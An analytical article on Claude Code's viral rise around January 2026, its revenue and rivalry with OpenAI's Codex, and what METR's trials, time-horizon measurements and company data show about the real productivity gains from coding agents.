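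Anthropic did much better with businesses. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures estimated in December that 40% of companies' spending on language models went to Anthropic, 27% to OpenAI and 21% to Google. For programming alone, it put Anthropic's share at 54%. Menlo is a large investor in Anthropic, so its estimates warrant some caution, but Anthropic's revenue also suggests a strong position with businesses.

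Both pictures can be right because they are based on different measures. Traffic share gives a student's free visit the same weight as a visit from an engineer whose employer pays thousands of dollars a year. It also mostly misses Claude Code, which a programmer can use in a terminal all day without opening Claude's website.

Claude Code users spent far more per person than OpenAI's users. Cat Wu's figure of $6 a day for each active user in spring 2025 comes to about $1,500 over 250 working days. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, when the company's revenue was running at around $50 billion a year. That is about $42 a year per user, even including all of OpenAI's business sales. A company could therefore earn a lot of money from a small number of programmers, who are also the people most likely to post about programming tools.

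### What the viral month changed

Press reports in January often mixed two measures of Claude's popularity, and Olson gave both in one sentence. Similarweb found that Claude's web audience in December was more than double its size a year earlier, while Sensor Tower found that daily desktop visitors in early January were up 12% from the month before.

The first figure covers a year's growth, and the holiday excitement filled only the last few days of that year. The second is closer to the effect of the viral month. A site that doubles its audience over a year at a steady pace grows about 6% a month, so 12% is roughly twice the normal rate. Some of that increase was probably people returning to work after Christmas. Web traffic therefore seems to have grown only modestly in the month that people compared to the launch of ChatGPT.

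Revenue moved much more. Claude Code's run rate had reached $1 billion in November. On 12 February Anthropic announced that it was above $2.5 billion and had more than doubled since the start of the year. The run rate was therefore roughly $1.25 billion at most on 1 January, so it had grown by about a quarter or less since the November milestone. Anthropic also reported that weekly users had doubled since 1 January and business subscriptions had quadrupled.

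These figures are consistent with programmers trying the tool over the break and then getting their employers to pay for it. But many companies start new budgets in January, which could also explain them. Anthropic published the figures when it announced that it had raised $30 billion from investors, so it had an incentive to pick the most flattering ones.

The larger increase came in spring. *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (字母榜, 2026), a Chinese analysis of the rivalry with Codex, put Claude Code's run rate at over $6 billion at the end of March, over $10 billion a month later and over $14 billion by June. Anthropic had released newer models by then, so Opus 4.5 and the holidays can't account for all of this growth.

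*An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), an article in Epoch AI's newsletter, raises the possibility that coding agents reached a critical threshold around the release of Opus 4.5. It compares this with the launch of ChatGPT, which turned a niche product into a business with $1 billion in annual revenue. It adds that, in that case, Anthropic's growth would soon slow, as OpenAI's did in 2024.

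### The dispute over other companies' harnesses

On 9 January, with enthusiasm for Claude Code near its height, Anthropic angered some of its keenest customers by starting to block other companies' harnesses from using Claude subscriptions. The best known of these harnesses was OpenCode, a free rival to Claude Code, which let users log in with a Claude subscription and labelled their requests as if they came from Claude Code.

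Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on Claude Code, explained that Anthropic had tightened its safeguards against this kind of imitation, which its terms already prohibited. He said outside harnesses produced unusual traffic and didn't send the diagnostic data that Anthropic needed when customers reported problems. The new safeguards also banned some users' accounts by mistake, and Anthropic said it was reversing those bans. Developers could still use Claude in OpenCode if they paid per token.

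Heavy users got much less for their money at Opus 4.5's standard prices than on the $200 monthly plan. At those prices, $200 buys 8 million tokens of output or 40 million of input, and a subscriber could use far more than that in a month. Anthropic could hardly afford to be that generous with everyone. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), an analysis of the company's prospectus for selling shares to the public, reports that Anthropic's revenue in the last quarter of 2025 was only about two-thirds of what it spent on computing. Subscribers who ran agents in a loop all night on flat-rate plans widened that gap.

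Anthropic also had a commercial reason for the block. The cheap tokens attracted people to Claude Code, where they would get used to Anthropic's commands and extensions. In OpenCode, they could keep the discount and still switch to a rival's model. David Heinemeier Hansson, who created the web framework Ruby on Rails, called the block hostile to customers. OpenAI took advantage of the dispute and worked with OpenCode to let people use their Codex subscriptions there.

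Anthropic was within its rights to impose the block, and the complaint about diagnostic data sounds genuine. But it had allowed the practice long enough for people to depend on it, and it gave them no notice. The block also made the company look stingy, because it came in the same week as the complaints about limits after the holiday offer. Anthropic doesn't seem to have lost much business, judging by Claude Code's revenue over the next month.

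### The case for Codex, and Google's quieter position

Several people argued at the time that Codex was at least as good as Claude Code. Peter Steinberger preferred it for large changes, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models scored nearly the same on the main programming tests. Codex was also growing quickly before people began talking about a Claude moment. WIRED reported, citing people with direct knowledge, that Codex's usage rose from about 5% of Claude Code's in September 2025 to about 40% in January 2026.

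虎嗅网's *被骂了一年的Codex，怎么突然爆了？* (2026), a Chinese business site's article on Codex's recovery, gave a lower estimate. It put Codex at about 600,000 weekly users at the start of 2026 and at under 25% of Claude Code's total in the first quarter. The two estimates may measure usage differently, since a smaller number of heavy users could produce 40% of the activity. Codex was well behind by either estimate, but it was catching up during the weeks when Claude Code got most of the attention.

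The same article blamed OpenAI for the slow start. Codex came out in April 2025, two months after Claude Code, and OpenAI at first treated it as a research project with far fewer resources than ChatGPT. It worked badly on Windows, and many developers thought Claude understood large programs better. That last point was debatable by December, but reputations take time to change. Codex's slowness probably also hurt it with people trying an agent for the first time over Christmas.

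Google had more reason to be confident about consumers than about programmers, and one of its own engineers, Jaana Dogan, had given Claude Code some of its most widely shared praise. But Google also gains when Anthropic does well, so it could lose programmers to Claude Code and still be paid for the computers that ran it. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reported that Amazon, Google and Microsoft resell Anthropic's models and that Anthropic owes the three companies at least $269 billion for computing.

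OpenAI responded more directly, releasing a desktop app for managing several Codex agents at once on 2 February. On 5 February it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the same day that Anthropic released Opus 4.6. OpenAI called its model the first that had been instrumental in creating itself. According to 虎嗅网, the two models tied on a general intelligence index, but GPT-5.3-Codex led by more than 10% on a core programming test. Opus 4.5 had been Anthropic's newest model for only ten weeks, so anyone choosing a tool because of the January posts was now choosing between newer models.

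OpenAI and Anthropic then both bought Super Bowl ads. OpenAI, which had a mass audience, promoted Codex. Anthropic, which sold mostly to businesses, mocked OpenAI's plans to put ads in ChatGPT by showing assistants that stopped mid-conversation to recommend a product.

Codex had 1.6 million weekly users by early March and more than 2 million by the middle of the month. In April, Reuters reported that pressure from Claude Code had led OpenAI to move resources into Codex and business tools. This shift by the larger company may be the clearest effect of Claude Code's viral month on the industry.

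### The fall in software shares

In January David Hsu, who runs the business software company Retool, told Olson that the bigger story would come when the technology went beyond software engineering. Investors soon reached the same conclusion and reacted sharply.

On 30 January Anthropic released 11 plugins for Cowork. Each combined skills and connections to outside services for a type of job, such as sales or finance. The legal plugin could review contracts and sort non-disclosure agreements by how much attention they needed. On Tuesday 3 February, shares in companies that sell software and information to professionals fell sharply.

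| Company or group | What it sells | Approximate fall on 3 February |
|---|---|---|
| LegalZoom | Online legal services | 20% |
| Thomson Reuters | Legal and tax information, news | 16% |
| RELX | Legal and scientific information | 14% |
| Wolters Kluwer | Legal, tax and medical information | 13% |
| Goldman Sachs basket of US software shares | Business software | 6% |

Bloomberg put the total loss that day at about $285 billion, a figure that also included financial companies.

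Analysts gave several reasons. Anthropic had mostly sold models to companies that built their own products on top, and it now seemed to be competing with them. Morgan Stanley's analysts took the legal plugin as a sign of growing competition for Thomson Reuters. Others worried because many software companies sell a subscription for each employee. A customer that pays $50 a month for each of 100 employees spends $60,000 a year. If agents allow 60 people to do the same work, the bill falls to $36,000, even if the software remains essential. And if Claude Code could write a replacement cheaply, some customers might cancel their subscriptions.

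Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, called the idea that AI would replace software illogical, arguing that agents would use existing tools instead of rebuilding them. He sells the chips that agents run on, but he had a point about the plugin. It consisted largely of written instructions and didn't include the cases and commentary that lawyers pay Thomson Reuters for. Anthropic also told users to have a lawyer check the results. The plugin was a more serious threat to companies that mainly sell convenient forms, which may be why LegalZoom's shares fell furthest.

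The decline also began before the plugins came out. An index of North American software shares dropped about 15% in January, its worst month since October 2008, while investors were reading about executives who had built a year's worth of software in a week. The plugins then gave investors a specific product to fear, and the size of the fall is better evidence of how nervous they were than of what Cowork could do.

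### Codex overtakes on users

Codex grew faster than Claude Code over the summer. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported more than 5 million weekly users on 2 June, over six times as many as in February. About 20% were office workers rather than developers, and that group was growing more than three times as fast.

On 9 July OpenAI released GPT-5.6, moved Codex into ChatGPT's desktop app and launched ChatGPT Work, an agent for office work. Within days, more than 8 million people were using Codex or ChatGPT Work, according to 董's report on the financial site Wallstreetcn, *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万*. OpenAI struggled to keep up with demand. It reduced the context window from 372,000 tokens to 272,000, partly because the larger one had caused unexpected charges. But it also reset everyone's usage limits and left its five-hour cap switched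 off.

Hours after OpenAI announced its 7 millionth user, Anthropic raised Claude Code's weekly limits by 50% and extended a discount on its new model, Claude Fable 5. This competition helped subscribers more than their complaints about limits in January had.

OpenAI's agents reached about 20 million weekly users in August and more than 35 million by the end of September, according to IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). These totals can't be compared directly with the 600,000 at the start of the year because, since July, they have combined Codex with ChatGPT Work, which people also use for tasks such as making slides. OpenAI can also offer its agents to the more than one billion people who already use ChatGPT, a reach Anthropic can't match.

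Claude Code's growth nearly stopped in July. The tracking firm TickerTrends estimated its run rate at $14.3 billion on 6 July, $14.4 billion on 27 July and $15.1 billion on 10 August. 字母榜 reported that it grew 5.2% over the four weeks to 10 August, while Codex grew 20.8%. To explain the slowdown, the article argued that programmers had been the easiest people to convert because they already worked at computers, had clear tasks and could test the results. Once most of them had an agent, growth had to come from other professions or from persuading people to switch.

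### Revenue and models by December 2026

By then, Anthropic's lead in revenue was much larger than its 2% of web traffic would suggest. At the end of 2025, its run rate was less than half of OpenAI's. 虎嗅网's edition of the 字母榜 article reported that Anthropic first earned more than OpenAI in the second quarter of 2026.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Run rate, end of 2025 | $9 billion | about $21 billion |
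| Revenue, April to June 2026 | $11.6 billion | $6.7 billion |
| Run rate, about the end of July 2026 | $65 billion | over $40 billion |
| Run rate, late November 2026 | $81 billion | about $50 billion |

The run rates for 2025 and July come from You and Bye. OpenAI's 2025 figure is calculated from their combined total of $30 billion. Anthropic's November figure comes from *AI*, Parekh's (2026) newsletter comparison of the two companies.

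Parekh put OpenAI's annualized revenue at about $70 billion, which was almost certainly too high. Mills had reported on Axios in September that the company was nearing that level (*Scoop*, 2026), but nine days later she lowered the figure to $50 billion (*OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, 2026). Revenue was still about $50 billion at the end of November, and the company's quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

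Comparisons between the two also depend on accounting. When a cloud company resells Claude, Anthropic can count the customer's whole payment as revenue or only its own share. But the difference would have to be enormous to cancel a gap of $31 billion a year.

Most of Anthropic's lead came from large customers. Tully reported that Anthropic had 11,900 customers paying more than $100,000 a year, up from 950 at the end of September 2025. Programmers seem to remain the most valuable users. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that people who don't code bring in an average of less than $75 a month each on Anthropic's plan for large companies. Claude Code accounted for a little under a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the summer, up from about a seventh the previous autumn, though companies that buy the models directly also use many of them for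 programming.

*Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* (Rojas, 2026) reported that two companies took 70% of business spending on coding tools, and that one of them had a large and growing lead. Judging by their revenue, the leader is Anthropic and the other is OpenAI. If so, Codex's huge gain in users had not yet led to a similar gain in business spending.

Anthropic's growth slowed in the autumn. Wheatley (2026), in *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B*, reported third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, up 45% on the quarter before. Blodget (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)*, argued that this hid a sudden stop, because almost all of the increase had happened before the quarter began. The arithmetic supports him. Anthropic's run rate at the end of July was $65 billion, or about $5.4 billion a month. If it earned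 that much in July, it averaged only $5.7 billion a month in August and September. In November the run rate was $81 billion, or $6.75 billion a month, so growth had picked up again, though it was far slower than in the spring.

Parekh gave Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models the same score, 174, on an index that combines many tests, and called the frontier a two-horse race. This leaves out Google, which had released Gemini 4 and still had a far larger consumer business than Anthropic. But it is a fair description of coding agents, because Google had not produced one that programmers discussed as they had discussed Claude Code in January. Google's parent company, Alphabet, was also among the companies that bought shares when Anthropic went public on 19 November.

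By then, Anthropic was no longer losing money on computing. In the second quarter it took in about $2.08 for each dollar it spent on computing, three times the ratio at the end of 2025. It had also signed contracts for $630 billion of future capacity. Tully calculated that it can't cancel about $441 billion of that, so it will owe the money even if programmers stop preferring Claude. The $441 billion is more than five years of revenue at November's rate.

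## What measurements since January 2026 show about productivity

Anthropic's revenue shows how much companies would pay for coding agents, but not how much time the agents saved. The best-known study of this came out in July 2025, six months before Claude Code went viral, and found that AI made experienced programmers slower.

### The 2025 trial

METR is a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. Two of its staff, Joel Becker and Nate Rush, recruited 16 experienced software engineers for the trial, according to Fortune. Between February and June 2025, the engineers worked through 246 real tasks on open-source projects they already contributed to. The engineers chose the tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one.

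METR's engineers did a randomly chosen set of their tasks by hand, so those tasks should have been about as hard as the rest. The self-published trials of January 2026 had no such comparison.

Tasks took the engineers 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

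The slowdown is weak evidence about Claude Code with Opus 4.5, because the engineers knew their projects well, which left less for an AI to contribute, and most of them used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Their misjudgment of their own speed is more relevant, since nearly every speedup reported in January was a personal estimate. The engineers' estimates were off by about 40 percentage points. Someone who feels 20% faster could easily be mistaken by that much, but someone who feels five times as fast would have to be much further off to have gained nothing.

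### The follow-up, and the developers who wouldn't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with much the same design as the first. It published the results on 24 February (METR, 2026), after collecting more than 800 tasks from 57 developers with a median of ten years' experience. Ten had taken part in the first trial. The other 47 came from a wider range of projects, some smaller and newer.

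For the ten returning developers, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new recruits, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero. The trial began three months before Anthropic released Opus 4.5, so some of the data concern older models.

METR didn't trust these estimates. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. One developer compared working without it to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some developers.

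Between 30% and 50% of participants told METR that they hadn't submitted certain tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20 hours.

A trial can understate how much time AI saves if developers leave out the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Nine take two hours each with or without AI, and the tenth takes 20 hours by hand or two with AI. Using AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20. If the developer keeps the tenth task out of the trial, the other nine take 18 hours either way, and AI appears to save no time.

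Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks METR assigned them to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others had trouble saying how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while the agent ran. Work quality sometimes differed too, for instance in how many tests a developer wrote.

METR concluded that its estimate was probably a lower bound, and that developers were probably benefiting more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier. It called its data only very weak evidence for the size of the improvement, which seems right. The developers' reluctance to work without AI is evidence that they valued the tools, though the first trial had shown that people can value a tool that slows them down.

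Fixing the design is difficult. METR considered running shorter, more intensive experiments with better pay, and giving every developer the same fixed tasks. It could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing, which would stop people from holding back particular tasks. But even fewer developers would agree to take part, since they might have to work without AI for the whole experiment.

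### How the time horizon works

In its other well-known measurement, METR tests the models without a human user. It measures each task's difficulty by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time.

To calculate an agent's time horizon, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks and records how long they take. The agent then attempts each task about six times. METR plots the agent's success rate against the human time and fits a curve that falls as the tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

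METR added Opus 4.5 to its chart on 19 December 2025 with a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, the longest it had published. The horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. At an 80% success rate, Opus 4.5's horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. A curve through those two points gives the model about a 71% chance of completing a one-hour task and about a 43% chance of completing an eight-hour one. In January, Sequoia guessed that founders' agents could work reliably for about 30 minutes, which is close to the 80% figure.

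The estimate was also very imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, mainly because METR had only 14 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more. METR (2026) recalculated the figures on 29 January after expanding its tests from 170 tasks to 228, including 31 of that length. Opus 4.5's horizon rose to 5 hours 20 minutes, with an interval from 2 hours 50 minutes to about 12 hours. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. In March it corrected a mistake in the calculations behind the January figure.

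Later models soon became too capable for METR's tests to measure reliably. In mid-January, Ajeya Cotra, who joined METR that winter, had predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. In March she called this much too conservative, because Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The uncertainty interval for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that its tests couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

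On 20 November METR published an update with much longer tasks, some of which require more judgement. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned that measuring these abilities was also becoming more difficult. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons were doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week is 7.5 times Opus 4.5's revised horizon and matches the top of the range Cotra had thought likely. But METR had changed the tasks between the two measurements, and most of the human times in the new set were estimates.

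Two statisticians' checks suggest that the trend is more reliable than any single figure. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounts for uncertainty in estimates of how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The time horizons were much less stable. A consistent error in these estimates as large as the usual difference between two people would make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter.

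Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questioned the assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Using METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models, he found that difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes, then rose steadily. Extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes Opus 4.5's horizon more impressive than it looks on the chart, and some of the earlier progress less impressive.

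### Why a five-hour horizon doesn't save five hours

The horizon describes how hard the tasks are. People often misread it as the time an agent can work alone, and METR (2026) corrected this in January. Agents usually take much less time than a person would on the tasks they can finish. The horizon doesn't measure time saved either, because somebody has to describe the task, check the result, and deal with the failures.

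Suppose a programmer has a job that would take five hours by hand, and an agent has an even chance of doing it. The programmer spends half an hour describing the job and half an hour checking the result, and does the job by hand if the agent fails. On average this takes 1 + 0.5 × 5 = 3.5 hours, which saves an hour and a half. If describing and checking take two and a half hours, the agent saves nothing. If the programmer misses a mistake, it has to be fixed later, which may take much longer.

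The programmer may also need less than five hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its human times are for people new to the task, much as a freelancer would be. An engineer who has worked on the code for years might finish a job rated at five hours in two, so the agent would save time only if it took less than two hours. This may partly explain why METR's first trial found a slowdown among people working on their own projects.

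Most of METR's original tasks were also well defined, with answers a program could check, while real work is often messier. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when METR judged the whole result instead of only running automatic tests. A change can pass every test and still be unacceptable to a project's maintainers.

The November update included tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models had to design a test that METR could use in its research, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports some improvement on test design, with Claude Opus 5.5 reaching "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

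In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer and investor Ramez Naam tried to measure how far the tests overstate what agents do at work, using data that OpenAI and Google had published about their staff's use of agents. Faisal reported that Naam found a time horizon at 80% reliability of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes inside Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

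The ratios make the comparison look worse than it is. METR hadn't measured those models this way, so Naam used other people's estimates, which derive a horizon from a model's score on a general index. Employees also sometimes give an agent a job that nobody could do, which METR's testers try to avoid doing. Naam discusses both objections. Even if they explain most of the gap, his figures are a good reason not to convert a horizon into working hours.

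### Commits and surveys of use

Early in 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Claude Code was writing 4% of all public commits on GitHub and forecast that the share would pass 20% by the end of the year. METR also cited a share of about 4% in February, as one of several kinds of data that might help where its trial had failed.

A 4% share is large for a product less than a year past its general release. The forecast, which still had a few weeks to run in early December, required that share to grow fivefold. This was plausible in the spring, when Claude Code's revenue was growing even faster than that, but it looked harder after July, when revenue growth nearly stopped and Codex was gaining users faster. A forecast for all coding agents together would have been safer than one for Claude Code alone.

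Claude Code could reach a 20% share of commits without taking over any of the work people used to do. Suppose people make 96 of every 100 commits and Claude Code makes four. If people kept making 96 and Claude Code made 24, it would account for a fifth of the new total of 120. The extra 20 commits might be valuable, or they might belong to projects that their owners abandon after a weekend.

Commits are a poor measure of value for other reasons too. A commit can be a corrected spelling mistake or a month of work, and Peter Steinberger made them far more often than Boris Cherny did. Public commits leave out most commercial software, which companies keep private. Counts also depend on a label that Claude Code adds to its commits by default. Users can turn the label off, and it stays on even if a person rewrote half the change.

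Measures of use can also become targets. Amazon shut down an internal leaderboard of employees' token use after some of them gamed it, according to the VibecodedThis article *Developers Won't Work Without AI, and That's Starting to Worry Researchers*. Such a leaderboard gives employees who want a high rank a reason to let an agent run all night on something useless. The same article reports that Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months.

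Large surveys have found that nearly all programmers now use AI. DX, which measures the work of engineering teams, surveyed 121,000 developers at more than 450 companies and found that 92.6% used an AI coding tool at least once a month. JetBrains, which makes code editors, put the figure at 93%. Such wide use explains why METR had trouble finding people to work without AI. But these figures don't distinguish someone who asks a chatbot one question a month from someone like Cherny, and they don't measure how much anyone gained from using AI.

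METR also surveyed technical workers in early 2026, who reported that AI made their work between 1.6 and 2.1 times as valuable, according to VibecodedThis. Asking about value rather than speed is sensible, because a faster programmer may spend the extra time on things nobody needs. But respondents had to imagine their work without AI, and the engineers METR studied in 2025 had been wrong even about whether AI made them faster or slower.

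### What companies found in their own work

The companies that make the agents are among their heaviest users, and in the autumn of 2026 they published some measurements of their own output or let others measure it. These measurements reflect delivered work more closely than user counts do, but they cover research laboratories with unusually skilled staff and very large budgets.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that the company's researchers were contributing code faster and running more experiments. It also said that OpenAI's system could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But OpenAI warned that overall progress would probably lag behind these increases, because research has many other bottlenecks. People still set priorities and judged which results were worth pursuing. An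 AI company has an interest in announcing fast progress, so OpenAI's caution about its own figures deserves some weight.

The agents' results varied widely by task in OpenAI's next set of figures, in November. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that the agents completed without help 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. They succeeded 79% of the time at checking on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to running models.

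Some OpenAI researchers were using up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day, a cost that a calculation of time saved leaves out. If an agent halves the time a job takes but costs more than the programmer's wages for the hours saved, the company loses money. That may be worthwhile for OpenAI in a race with its rivals, but not for a firm that makes accounting software.

*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the outside group METR, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own AI research. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models had recently been improving about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times), and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

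If AI accounted for most of that increase, the central estimate is that it made Anthropic's research 1.5 to 2 times as fast. That would be a very large effect for a whole company, and the estimate is much better evidence than a chief executive's impression. But outsiders can't check it properly, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence was also ambiguous. Faster model improvement doesn't show how much more an average programmer gets done, since improving a model also depends on computing power and a few very good ideas.

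Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested six models in November on tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none met the standard the group expects of its employees. A draft below that standard can still save time if it is easy to fix. Brown's poker solver in January was useful, but it took an expert to fix.

Faster coding may also leave a company with more maintenance. The Next Web warned that a team could look more productive for months before the bugs in its new code appeared, but the article didn't measure this effect. Studies of agent-written code in public projects offer only mixed support for the concern. A fair measurement of delivery would have to follow a team for a year or more, and by then its agents would be several models out of date.

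### Young programmers

If agents made programmers several times as productive, employers might need fewer of them, and beginners would probably be affected first. Using payroll records, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford found that employment of American software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20% between late 2022 and July 2025. Opus 4.5 was not yet out by then, and Claude Code had been on general sale for only two months, so neither can have caused the fall. Other AI tools may have contributed, and so may higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. In January, Andrew Duca dropped his plans to hire engineers, which shows how a coding agent could add to such a fall. But cheaper software can also create jobs, and The Next Web reported that companies were hiring "vibe coders", and engineers who work at customers' offices, at unprecedented rates.

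### Five times, fifty times and 1.2 times

The table shows METR's results, converted to speed multipliers, alongside two claims from January. A multiplier of 2 means doing a task in half the time.

| Source of the figure | Speed with AI, compared with working without it |
|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers, early 2025 | 0.84 (range 0.72 to 0.98) |
| Second trial, ten returning developers | 1.22 (range 0.92 to 1.61) |
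| Second trial, 47 new developers | 1.04 (range 0.92 to 1.18) |
| Andrew Duca's estimate of his productivity | about 5 |
| Malte Ubl's project, by the calendar | about 50 |

Duca's and Ubl's figures are far outside the ranges from the trials, but they aren't necessarily exaggerated. The trials mostly measured work with older models, missed the tasks on which AI would have helped most, and averaged over all the work developers submitted, while Ubl described one project that had gone well. If a tool did one job in ten 20 times as fast and didn't help with the rest, developers would report many dramatic speedups, but the average time saved would be under 10%.

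Programmers also do more than write code. Suppose a programmer spends 40% of the week coding and the rest in meetings, planning, reviewing colleagues' work and finding out what customers want. If an agent makes the coding 50 times as fast, the week's work takes 0.6 + 0.4 ÷ 50 = 0.608 of a week, so the programmer is about 1.6 times as productive. Even if the coding took no time, that figure couldn't pass 1.67. To become five times as productive, a programmer would have to hand 80% of the job to an agent that did it instantly and needed no checking.

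Duca and Dan Shipper, who also gave a figure of about five, might object that agents can do much of the planning and reviewing too. That was somewhat true in January and is more true now. Someone who runs a small company and builds a new product alone may also spend most of their time coding, unlike a programmer at a bank. Most of the January claims about whole jobs came from people with a lot of freedom in how they spent their day.

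The comparison also depends on what people would have done without AI. Ubl's project would have taken him a year by hand, so he probably would never have started it, and finishing it with AI didn't save him 51 weeks. Some developers told METR that agents had changed the kinds of tasks they attempted, so comparing times on the same task can't capture the whole benefit. The value of the extra work is harder to judge, because people usually do their most important jobs first, and many of the programs that agents made possible were ones their owners had been content without.

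METR's trials could instead understate the speedup from AI when people ran several agents at once. For example, a programmer might give agents three tasks that would each take an hour by hand, and finish all three in 90 minutes. If each task is recorded as taking 90 minutes, AI would appear to make every task take 50% longer, even though the programmer finished in half the time. Cherny and Steinberger both ran several agents at once.

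The second trial's figures are therefore probably too low for a skilled user of Opus 4.5, perhaps by a lot, and the January multipliers are much too high for an ordinary programming job. No measurement has found a fivefold gain across a whole job. The technical workers' estimate of 1.6 to 2.1 times the value is easier to believe, partly because someone who spends half the week coding could only about double their output by coding faster, but it also relies on self-reports.

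### Later judgements of the turning point

Most programmers who had praised the tools in January still thought months later that something important had changed. In February, Andrej Karpathy wrote that coding agents basically hadn't worked before December and basically had since, with some caveats. This was a much firmer statement than his complaints in December about feeling behind. But by February he was also using newer models, and two months of practice had made him better at directing them.

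The data scientist Max Woolf had been openly sceptical of coding agents. After trying them at length, he wrote in late February that Opus 4.5 and the models after it were an order of magnitude better than those released only months earlier. He was annoyed that he couldn't say this publicly without sounding like someone selling AI. He had kept giving the agents jobs that would have taken him months, hoping to find where they would fail, but they kept doing them correctly.

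Woolf's tests are good evidence that an expert who wanted the agents to fail had trouble making them fail, but they don't measure ordinary work. He set the tasks himself and knew enough to judge the results. His figure of an order of magnitude was an impression, as was Duca's factor of five.

Martin Fowler, a well-known writer on software design, was using the phrase "November Inflection" in May. By then it was spreading among people who read one another's blogs, so several writers repeating it shouldn't count as several independent findings. METR's chart only partly supports the idea of an inflection. Opus 4.5 set a clear record for time horizon at 50% reliability but did no better than its predecessors at 80%, and the confidence intervals were wide enough to be consistent with either a large jump or a small one.

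Simon Willison, who had also come to this view by the spring, published "Three LLM inflection points in twelve months" in November 2026. If there were three, the change people noticed over the holidays was less exceptional than it seemed in January. It is also harder to tell how much any one model affected productivity, because METR had barely finished its second trial when Anthropic replaced Opus 4.5.
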